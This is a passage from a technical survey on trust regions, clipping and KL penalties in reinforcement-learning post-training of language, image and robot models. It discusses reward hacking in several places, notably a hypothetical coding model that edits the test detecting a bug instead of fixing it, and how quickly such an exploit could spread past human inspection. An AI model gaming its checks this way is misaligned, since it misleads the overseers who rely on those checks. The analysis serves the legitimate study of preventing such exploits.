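TRPO's constraint requires second derivatives, which are too expensive to compute for large models. PPO approximates the constraint by clipping. Let r = π(a)/π_old(a) be the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. PPO maximizes

E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A ) ],

where clip(·) replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Both ε values are often 0.2. If an action did better than expected, training raises its probability until r passes 1 + ε_high, where the gradient becomes zero. If the action did worse, training lowers its probability until r falls below 1 − ε_low. Gradients that bring the ratio back toward 1 always count. GRPO uses the same formula, with A measured against the group's average reward.

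Clipping is related to a trust region because the average of |r − 1| over actions from the old policy is exactly twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes clipping as a limit on a noisy, one-sample estimate of that distance.

Clipping limits policy changes only loosely. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so nothing gets clipped. Ackermann and colleagues make only one update per batch, so their version of GRPO reduces to plain REINFORCE. With several updates per batch, clipping stops pushing an action's ratio further once it passes the limit, but updates for other actions change the same weights and can still move that ratio further. Tightening the limit to 0.0001 did not stop over-optimization in Çağatan and Akgün's larger model.

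Qi and colleagues also derive an improvement bound for language models. Its penalty is 2ξT(T−1)·D², where T is the number of tokens, ξ the largest reward, and D the largest total variation distance at any token. For a 1,000-token answer with rewards up to 1, D has to stay below 0.00007 to keep this penalty under 0.01. In practice, people use limits about 2,000 times looser, so the theory motivates these methods but doesn't guarantee improvement at those limits.

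### Small steps add up

Suppose each update moves the mean of a Gaussian policy by 0.1 standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence per update is then 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting policy is 10²/2 = 50 nats. The 100 per-update divergences add up to only 0.5 nats, so using a chart of KL per update to estimate the total divergence would understate it by 99%.

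If the updates pointed in random directions, the expected divergence from the starting policy would also be 0.5 nats. The divergence is larger when the updates consistently point in the same direction, as they do when the reward function keeps rewarding the same exploit.

The same happens with clipping. Even if no ratio passed 1.2, an action's probability could grow by a factor of 1.2ⁿ over n batches. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million could exceed 50% after 72 batches.

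### Resetting the reference

A KL penalty with an occasionally updated reference falls between a fixed reference and a trust region. Engineers train with the penalty for a while, replace the reference with a copy of the current policy, and continue training.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, uses these resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving. As the model moves away from its reference, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, and the policy then hardly changes. The team reset both the reference and the optimizer's memory of past gradients when validation scores fell or stopped rising. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, scores kept improving. Over eight runs, the full method raised average scores by 14.7% on mathematics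 and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of answers per prompt, so these gains can't be attributed to the resets alone.

The effect on the optimal policy is easy to work out. With reference π₀ and penalty strength β, the first stage has the optimum π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(R/β). The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so its optimum is

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(R/β) ∝ π₀·exp(2R/β).

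After k stages, the exponent is kR/β, so the policy is the optimum of a single run against π₀ with strength β/k. In the worked example with the trusted reference and β = 0.1, the exploit is 0.04 times as likely as the useful action after one stage, 0.8 times after two and 16 times after three. If the reference gives both actions the same probability, as an untrained head might, the exploit is 20 times as likely after one stage and 400 times after two.

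Resets should therefore work no better than a weaker penalty, and eventually be just as unsafe. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with gold and proxy reward models like those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
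| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smallest Pythia model, none of the single runs tried with weaker penalties reached the same true reward as the resets. This is surprising because Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The equivalence between k stages and one run at β/k holds only at the optimum, and real runs stop before reaching it, so the route a policy takes can affect its true reward.

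Ackermann and colleagues think resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank again and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's current answers, so the next stage started where the proxy was more reliable. They therefore recommend delaying each reset until training has gone past the point where the reward stops rising. The same idea led them to penalize the gradient directly.

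The advantage didn't carry over to a broader set of instructions, where models trained with resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% at three sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. All of these models also began as competent assistants or summarizers. In a new action space, a reset makes whatever the policy has learned, including any exploit, part of the new reference. It does give people a chance to inspect the policy before accepting it as the reference.

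### How clipping changes entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory and in experiments that the lower and upper clipping limits have opposite effects on a policy's entropy. Suppose a language model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 1%, and the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability. The common token can never reach that limit, while the rare one reaches it at 1.2%. The tokens that reach the limits are therefore mostly rare. The upper limit stops rare tokens from becoming more common, which lowers entropy compared with unclipped training, while the lower limit stops them from becoming even rarer, which raises entropy.

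Park and colleagues' proof requires one token to have most of the probability, which is usually true of language models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the top token had a probability of at least 90% in 78% of the situations visited before training, and in 92% after 360 steps.

To isolate the effect of clipping, they copied a model's complete training state after one update and changed only the clipping for the next. In that update, switching on the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats, while switching on the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. The upper limit's effect was two to three times as large, which helps explain why equal limits tend to reduce entropy over a long run.

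With the upper and lower limits both set to 0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with correct rewards solved 53.5% of problems on four mathematics benchmarks at least once in 32 attempts, and its average accuracy per attempt was 38.0%. Removing the upper limit raised these figures to 58.5% and 38.2%, while removing the lower limit reduced them to 50.2% and 35.6%. Removing the upper limit therefore widened the range of problems the model could solve but barely changed its average accuracy. These differences are only moderately larger than the variation across three training runs.

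Higher entropy does not always improve results. In *Scaling Up RL*, tightening the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but gave worse results, and the best setting combined a lower limit of 0.2 with an upper limit of 0.4. Qi and colleagues removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 10%, and found that removing both limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but entropy then collapsed and performance dropped.

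### Training on random rewards

Experiments with random rewards show most clearly that clipping can change a policy by itself. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with rewards decided by coin flip, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they estimated that its contribution to the training objective was at most about one-seventeenth of the unclipped part.

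Park and colleagues found that clipped training on random rewards also reduced entropy in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned anything, since a policy can concentrate probability on certain actions even when the reward contains no information about them.

An untrained head should not show this bias at first. When Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights on random rewards, its entropy stayed roughly constant, because no token was much more likely than the others. The bias should appear once a few actions become more likely than the rest.

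The starting distribution also matters without clipping. For a policy with two actions, Chen and colleagues calculate that unclipped training on random rewards lowers entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability below about 82%, and raises it if the probability is higher. Park and colleagues look at effects proportional to the step size, which cancel under random rewards without clipping. Chen and colleagues include the smaller effects that remain.

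Turning clipping off can preserve variety, but it risks a training collapse that clipping helps prevent. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without clipping, its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, even though the rewards were random. They suggest that strong models can benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are already correct, so fewer rewards go to wrong ones. Around step 150, however, the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply.

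### Limiting the shift in probability

The probability ratio that PPO clips is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. A drop from 99% to 80% moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, so PPO with a clipping limit of 0.2 does not clip it.

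Qi and colleagues' alternative, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), measures the change in the distribution instead. It ignores a token's gradient only if the update would push the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence D already exceeds a threshold δ. Computing D over a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses

D ≈ |π(a) − π_old(a)|,

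the change in the sampled token's own probability. A version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

The method also has to account for a mismatch between the programs that large training systems use to generate text and to compute gradients. The same weights give slightly different probabilities in each. To study the resulting instability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. DPPO stayed stable when it measured distance from the probabilities of the policy that generated the text, but collapsed when it measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training program.

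Most of the instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, which were on below-average answers and had cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5 was too loose. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing a high-probability token damages the model's existing knowledge.

In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO. It also raised the score from a learned reward model faster and further. At least some of that gain was probably real improvement rather than exploitation of the reward model, because one of the models trained on this reward also won 80.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate chat benchmark.

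DPPO's threshold is abrupt, and a token past it gets no push back toward its old probability. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, therefore multiply each token's gradient by a smooth weight. Their method, DRPO, uses

w = 1 − |π(a) − π_old(a)|/δ

when the update moves the token's probability away from its old value, and a plus sign when it moves the probability back. The weight is meant to reach zero at the boundary and turn negative beyond it, which pulls the policy back.

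Across six settings, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the alternatives. GRPO often collapsed when the hardware used low-precision arithmetic. Training with no trust region sometimes worked very well, but accuracy dropped in three of the six settings, once from 25% to 17%. Yao and colleagues credit the pull back toward the boundary for most of DRPO's advantage. However, they give DRPO's threshold as 12.5, and a probability can't change by more than 1. If 12.5 is δ itself, the weight stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and never turns negative, so a much gentler effect would have to explain the results.

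Later work changes details of DPPO. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions its use of the same threshold at every position in an answer. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) keeps the divergence limit but replaces DPPO's test of whether an update moves the policy outward, because that test still depends on the sampled token's ratio.

Limiting probability shifts instead of ratios leaves people less time to notice reward hacking, a drawback these papers don't test. Ratio clipping slows the growth of rare actions, and an exploit may well be rare at first. With a ratio limit of 1.2, an exploit that begins at a probability of one in a million needs 72 batches to exceed 50%. With DPPO's recommended threshold of 0.15, it needs only four once the policy has sampled it. The probability limit also lets the policy learn good actions faster.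 In a new head with 1,000 equally likely actions, the best one needs four batches to exceed 50%, compared with 35 under ratio clipping.

### Do limited updates make training safer?

Some AI safety writers have suggested that limited updates make wildly unexpected strategies less likely. For example, a planner that searches over outcomes might blow up a burning building if its task is to get someone out as quickly as possible. Training a policy in small steps can only reinforce what the policy has tried, so explosions should become common only if something similar has already earned rewards. In support of this view, such failures seemed common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and less common in language models.

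The historical comparison is weak because language models are also much larger and first learn to imitate people. The argument about small steps is stronger, but it assumes that the policy starts with sensible behavior and rarely tries anything else, which isn't true of an untrained head. If the head samples uniformly from 100 actions and one is an exploit, it will probably try the exploit, and succeed with it, within its first few hundred attempts.

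Critics also point out that limits on word choice affect the style of an answer more than the plan behind it. Suppose a coding model reaches a point where it either fixes a bug or edits the test that detects the bug, and it edits the test 10% of the time. Switching to always editing the test is a change of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, at that one decision. Averaged over a 2,000-token answer, this is about 0.001 nats per token, and every sentence after the decision can be as fluent as before. With a ratio limit of 1.2 per batch, the model could go from editing the test 10% of the time to 90% in 13 batches.

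A KL penalty toward a pretrained model works somewhat like quantilization, because it selects from behavior that people already consider reasonable. But this protection weakens if each training stage uses the previous stage as its reference. Even with true quantilizers, the ceilings would multiply from stage to stage, as they do from step to step. The text may stay sensible throughout because each stage starts from a fluent model and stays close to it, so fluency is weak evidence that the later strategies are acceptable.

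Small updates do allow time to catch an exploit, but only if someone inspects the sampled episodes. An exploit that the policy uses in 1% of episodes has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 of them. Under a strict ratio limit of 1.2, the exploit needs 22 more batches to exceed 50%, so an inspection every 10 batches would probably catch it before it dominated. Under a probability limit of 0.15, it needs only four batches. The inspectors also have to recognize the exploit, which is hard in an action space that nobody knows well.

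## Image generators and robot policies with continuous actions

Image generators are convenient for studying how limits on a policy work when its actions are continuous, because people can usually spot a ruined picture at a glance. Unlike an untrained head, an image generator also has a pretrained version that can serve as the reference, so researchers can train the same model with and without a KL penalty and compare the pictures.

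### Turning a generator into a policy

A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. During pretraining it sees mixtures

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

where x₀ is a real image, x₁ is noise and t is the noise level. It learns to predict the velocity v, the difference x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves a little way against the predicted velocity. Once the initial noise is fixed, so is the result. A deterministic sampler like this gives no useful probability ratio for clipping, and its KL divergence from any other deterministic sampler is infinite.

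Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise at every step. They also adjust the direction of the step, so that the images at each noise level keep the distribution they had before. A step of length Δt then produces

μ(x_t, t) + σ_t·√Δt·ε,

where ε is standard normal noise. This is a Gaussian policy whose action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The current policy and the reference have the same variance, so their KL divergence at each step is

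KL = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²·Δt).

Adding up the steps gives the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images.

The noise schedule determines how heavily this penalizes different changes. Liu and colleagues use σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where a sets the overall noise level. Substituting this into the formula gives

KL = (Δt/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v − v_ref‖².

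For steps of equal length, the penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1, when the model is refining details, as at t = 0.9, when it is forming the layout. The penalty is also 32 times as large when the noise level a is 0.1 as when it is 0.7. The paper uses 0.7 to encourage exploration. Less noise slowed learning, while far too much ruined the images and left the model with no reward to learn from.

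### Removing the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on three tasks:

- In the composition task, prompts ask for certain objects, colors and positions, and an object detector checks the result. A request for four giraffes earns less reward the further the count is from four.
- In the text task, the image has to contain a given phrase, and the reward falls with each wrong character.
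- In the preference task, the reward is PickScore, a model trained on human choices between images.

The composition and text rewards don't measure how good an image looks, so the team used several other quality models to score images generated from a separate set of varied prompts. In the table, DeQA measures visual defects, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward predict human preferences. Higher scores are better on every metric.

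| Training | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 composition, 0.59 text, 21.72 preference | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Composition, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Composition, KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
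| Preference, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| Preference, KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

On the composition and text tasks, removing the penalty barely improved task performance and made the images clearly worse. On the preference task, the quality scores hardly changed, but the model collapsed to a single style and produced nearly identical images from different random seeds. None of the scores in the table measures variety, so this collapse doesn't show up in them.

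Liu and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty does more than early stopping would. With the penalty, the model took longer to train but reached the same reward as without it and kept its image quality. Some prompts still led to reward hacking. By contrast, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward in language models depended only on how far the policy had moved. Both groups tested few settings, so the difference could come from the models, the rewards or the tuning.

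Even the runs without a penalty started from a model that already made good pictures, so the experiment probably understates how much a missing reference would harm an untrained head.

### Why clipping failed

Flow-GRPO also clips its updates, but the clipping did very little to restrain the model. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the probability ratio r between the new and old policies crossed each clipping limit. The ratio never crossed the upper limit, which is supposed to stop the model from reinforcing a good sample too strongly. It often crossed the lower limit, but only in the last denoising step.

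Their explanation starts from the Gaussian formula. The old policy generated the sample, so x = μ_old + σ√Δt·ε. Let Δμ = μ_old − μ be the difference between the old and new means. Subtracting one log-probability from the other gives

log r = −‖x − μ‖²/(2σ²Δt) + ‖x − μ_old‖²/(2σ²Δt)
= −‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt) − (Δμ·ε)/(σ√Δt).

The noise ε averages zero, so the last term vanishes on average, leaving

E[log r] = −‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt).

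For samples from the old policy, the average ratio is exactly 1 and the average log ratio is minus the KL divergence. Both hold for any kind of policy, including a language model. The typical ratio is below 1, with a few large ratios making up for many small ones. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that the average ratio is below 1, or that this distinguishes image generators from language models.

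The imbalance grows with d = ‖Δμ‖/(σ√Δt), the distance between the means in standard deviations. The share of ratios above 1 is 48% when d is 0.1, 31% when it is 1 and 2% when it is 4. Images easily reach high values of d because they consist of so many numbers. If an update shifts each of 65,536 values by 0.01 standard deviations, d is 2.56 and 10% of the ratios exceed 1.

(The ratios in the experiments were within about 0.001 of 1, much closer than the formula gives for a shift this large. This would make sense if the software averages the log ratio over all the values in an image. Averaging shrinks the shift and the spread equally, so the imbalance remains.)

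Good samples almost never reach the upper bound, so the model can keep reinforcing high-scoring images, including those that exploit the reward. The lower bound still limits updates away from bad images. The spread of the ratios also depends on the noise, so a single clipping range is too loose for the noisy early steps and too tight for the late ones.

### Repairing the clip

Wang and colleagues replace the log ratio with

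σ√Δt · ( log r + ‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt) ) = −Δμ·ε.

Adding back the average centers the values on zero, and multiplying by σ√Δt removes the direct effect of the noise level. Both limits then take effect at every step. The method also weights each step by 1/Δt because the steps contributed very unequally to training. Gradient sizes differed about twentyfold between steps before these changes and about 2.5-fold afterwards.

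The method, GRPO-Guard, was tested on two image generators, with no KL penalty in any run. The gold score in the table is the average score from three models of human preference, scaled so that each generator scores 1.00 before training.

| Generator and task | Task score, ordinary clipping | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, ordinary clipping | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, composition | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
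| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, preference | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev, composition | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With ordinary clipping, the task score rose and the gold score fell on both the composition and text tasks. Models trained with GRPO-Guard did about as well on the tasks and lost much less quality, or none. Human judges who compared 100 pairs of images per task also preferred GRPO-Guard for overall quality. In an ablation on the text task, centering the ratios alone prevented much of the decline, and equalizing their spread helped further but slowed learning slightly.

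Some of the benefit may come from smaller updates, since GRPO-Guard used a learning rate of 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion, compared with 0.0003 for ordinary clipping. The gold score can also miss failures. On the preference task, it rose to 1.16 under ordinary clipping even though the model was drawing nearly the same face for every seed and distorting people's bodies.

A working clip is a weaker safeguard than a trusted reference. On the composition task, Stable Diffusion's ImageReward score fell from 1.06 to 0.87 with GRPO-Guard, whereas it rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with Flow-GRPO's KL penalty. The two papers used different prompts, so only the direction of the changes is comparable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself. Like other trust regions, it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total, but engineers could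 use it on a new flow-matching head from the first update.

### Drift that earns no reward

Some of the damage may come from random drift rather than exploitation. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, point out that Flow-GRPO reinforces all the random noise that preceded a good image, though only a small part of it made the image better. The rest pushes the model in random directions unrelated to the reward, and over a long run this drift builds up into visible artifacts.

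Their method treats the whole sampling process as one action. It generates two slightly different images from the same initial noise, finds the direction from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one, and adjusts every sampling step in that direction. In their tests, the method reached higher rewards faster than Flow-GRPO and produced fewer artifacts.

A falling quality score doesn't prove that a model has found an exploit, because the model may have drifted instead. The right remedy depends on which happened, since less noisy updates reduce drift but could make a model better at finding a real exploit.

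### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty slows the learning of good behavior as well as bad. He and colleagues therefore apply it only to images whose reward looks suspicious. They compare each image's rank on the training reward with its ranks on two other reward models that play no part in the reward:

suspicion = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the others).

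An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 20% and 30% on the other two models, has a suspicion of 0.70. The penalty applies only to roughly the most suspicious 10% of images.

The method, GARDO, also replaces the reference with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of updates. Finally, GARDO gives more weight to good images that look unlike the others generated for the same prompt. Bad images get no such bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for images that are merely unusual.

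The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 after 600 training steps on text and 2,000 on composition. HPSv3 is a model of human preference that was not used in training.

| Method | Text: task score | Text: HPSv3 | Text: diversity | Composition: task score | Composition: HPSv3 | Composition: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
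| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned about as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. But on composition, its HPSv3 score was lower than that of both the starting model and the model trained with the ordinary penalty, which had learned less of the task. When He and colleagues continued GARDO's text run to 1,400 steps, the task score rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 slipped to 9.51.

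Penalizing a model for departing from a fixed reference can limit what it learns, as a counting test showed. The team trained the model to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which it had almost never managed before training. It succeeded 9% of the time after training with a penalty weight (β) of 0.04, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

For a new action space, the gate is the most promising part of GARDO because it uses additional reward models to decide which outputs to penalize. GARDO could use downloadable models that judge pictures, but nobody has such models for a new kind of tool or robot hand. The gate also misses any flaw that all the reward models share. It still needs a reference for the images it does penalize, and the resets gradually loosen that reference.

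### A robot that learned to push

Robot policies with flow-matching heads are mathematically the same as image generators, except that they output a short sequence of movements. Several robot projects have dropped the KL penalty. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains flow-based robot policies with clipping alone.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, removed the penalty because it uses memory and might prevent a robot from finding new behavior. Their robot model outputs movements as tokens with 256 possible values, because tokens come with the probabilities that reinforcement learning needs. The simulator gives a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. To encourage exploration, they raised the upper clipping limit, sampled actions more randomly, and discarded groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed.

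The average success rate on 12 two-armed tasks rose from 38.3% to 68.8%. On a simpler benchmark, LIBERO, a model that had seen only one demonstration per task improved from 48.9% to 96.9%. In tests on real robots, training in simulation raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%.

The robot also learned a method that was not in its demonstrations. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the robot grasps the can, lifts it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can into place instead. It learned to push in a similar task too, where it has to put one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", a shortcut by pushing, and present it as a discovery.

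The reward didn't depend on speed, so pushing most likely spread because it succeeded more often than grasping. A KL penalty could have kept it rare. Suppose the model initially pushes in one attempt in a thousand, and pushing succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 60% for grasping. With a β of 0.1, the optimal policy would push in only about 2% of attempts, rather than in all of them as it would without a penalty. But Li and colleagues didn't train a version with the penalty, so their results don't show that removing it was necessary.

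Freedom to explore did not help a model that had no initial skill. On five tasks, a model with no demonstrations for the task never succeeded, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised success from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised success from 28.2% to 50.4%. An untrained head with a pass-or-fail reward would face the same problem of having no successes to learn from.

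### The shirt-folding test

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried SimpleVLA-RL on a real robot that had to fold a shirt. The method performed poorly, and its gradients sometimes exploded. They blame the lack of a KL penalty, which they say makes training prone to collapse. They also say SimpleVLA-RL was not designed for flow-matching policies like theirs.

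Their own model, SyVLA, stays close to demonstrations in a different way. Each training batch combines the robot's recent attempts with demonstrations from similar-looking moments. The demonstrations always get an advantage of 1, which amounts to an imitation loss, while the robot's attempts get advantages between -0.8 and 0.8.

| Training after the initial demonstrations | Shirts folded |
|---|---|
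| SyVLA | 86% |
| SyVLA, with demonstrations chosen at random | 79% |
| More imitation, no reinforcement learning | 71% |
| Pi-RL, a method for flow-matching robots | 71% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 36% |
| SyVLA, without demonstrations during reinforcement learning | 21% |

Each model had only 14 attempts and the top four rows differ by at most two shirts, so their order could easily have been different. The two lowest results are far below those four, and also below what more imitation alone achieved.

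The two projects had very little in common apart from the algorithm:

| | SimpleVLA-RL's own tests | Shirt-folding test |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Discrete tokens | Continuous, from a flow-matching head |
| Training | In a simulator | On a real robot |
| Attempts | Hundreds per update | At most 200 per task for SyVLA |
| Reward | The simulator's success check | A person pressing a key |

The shirt-folding test doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues say that Pi-RL relies mainly on clipping for stability, yet it folded twice as many shirts as SimpleVLA-RL. A poor fit between SimpleVLA-RL and the flow-matching head is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for its lower count as the KL penalty. The best evidence for an anchor is that SyVLA fell from 12 shirts to three when the demonstrations were removed from reinforcement learning, but this supports an imitation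 loss, not a KL penalty.

The disagreement is also about unstable training, which is a different failure from the one pushing might represent. Wang and colleagues observed that a single update could ruin the robot's skills, and 200 attempts on a real robot leave little chance to recover from a bad one. A simulator can provide thousands of attempts, so Li and colleagues could do without an anchor. Neither group tested whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation of the reward.

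Exploration is more dangerous on a real robot than in an image generator, because the robot carries out its noisy actions, while the generator's noise affects only a picture. The robot often hit the table under Pi-RL, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the noise Pi-RL adds for exploration was the cause.

### Was pushing a gain or an exploit?

Whether pushing the can is better depends on what people wanted from the task. If they only wanted the can beside the pot, pushing is an improvement, and the demonstrations were needlessly complicated. If the can is open and full, the table scratches easily, or other objects are in the way, pushing earns the reward but does the job badly. The simulator gives both methods a reward of 1, so the reward can't be used to tell these cases apart.

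A KL penalty can't distinguish them either, because pushing is rare under the demonstrations and so is every good idea the demonstrators didn't have. The ten-object pictures were just as unusual for the original image generator, yet they were clearly an improvement, because the goal was to draw ten objects and anyone can count them.

Someone who knows what the can is for could judge the pushing by watching the robot move it. A trial on a real table would also help, since simulated friction may make pushing look more reliable than it is. Li and colleagues' real-world tests did not include the tasks in which pushing appeared. They count pushing as a gain, which is reasonable for the task as the simulator defines it, but they don't report checking what else it did.

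Engineers could add some of those checks to training, such as whether the can stays upright and how hard the gripper presses on it. As in GARDO, a penalty could then apply only to attempts that succeed at the task but fail a check. This would leave the robot free to push when pushing is harmless. They would still have to think of the checks, and for a new action space they would have to watch what the policy does before deciding what to measure.

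## Tool calls and latent reasoning in language models

Engineers can compute a KL penalty on tool calls because a language model writes them as text, but in latent reasoning some of the model's steps are vectors instead of words.

### What the penalty covers when a model uses a tool

An episode with a tool alternates between text that the model writes, a_t, and output that the tool returns, o_t. If h_t is the history so far, the probability of a whole episode under policy π is

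Π π(a_t|h_t) · P(o_t|h_t, a_t),

where P describes how the tool responds. The reference policy would get the same responses from the same calls, so P cancels when one episode probability is divided by the other, leaving

KL(episodes) = E[ Σ ln( π(a_t|h_t) / π_ref(a_t|h_t) ) ].

The penalty depends only on which calls the model chooses. If the reference is equally likely to read a file or erase it, a policy that always erases the file and a policy that always reads it are both 0.69 nats from the reference. A reference with vetted experience of the tool would give erasing a low probability, but an older model that never used the tool may not.

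The same cancellation explains why engineers leave tool outputs out of the loss. The derivative of an episode's log-probability contains only terms for the text that the model wrote. If the training code treats the whole transcript as model output, it also reinforces the tool's words whenever an episode goes well. With 200 tokens of model text and 2,000 tokens of search results, 91% of the terms in the loss would come from the tool's text. The KL term should exclude tool tokens too. If a chart counts their divergence as zero and averages over all 2,200 tokens, the reported divergence per token is one-eleventh of the true value for the model's text.

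### Unfamiliar outputs and warm starts

Tool outputs still influence the model through its context. A long error message may look unlike anything the model has written, which can make its next-token predictions very uncertain. If the model then samples a rare token and writes a malformed call, the resulting error message makes the context even more unfamiliar. Longer episodes are more likely to include a failed call. If each call has a 2% chance of failing, about a third of 20-call episodes contain at least one failure.

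Rare tokens also make training less stable. The derivative of ln π(token) with respect to the token's own score is 1 − π(token), which is close to 1 for a rare token and 0.01 for a token with 99% probability. The numerical mismatch between text generation and training also tends to distort the probabilities of rare tokens most. Lambert blames a similar mismatch for breakdowns in long tool-using episodes.

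A KL penalty can give only limited help here, because the reference policy is given the same unfamiliar output and may be no better at choosing the next action. This fits Ivison and colleagues' terminal experiments, where a small penalty made collapses less severe but didn't prevent them. They trained their final model without the penalty, so their results don't show whether it would have prevented the cheating they found.

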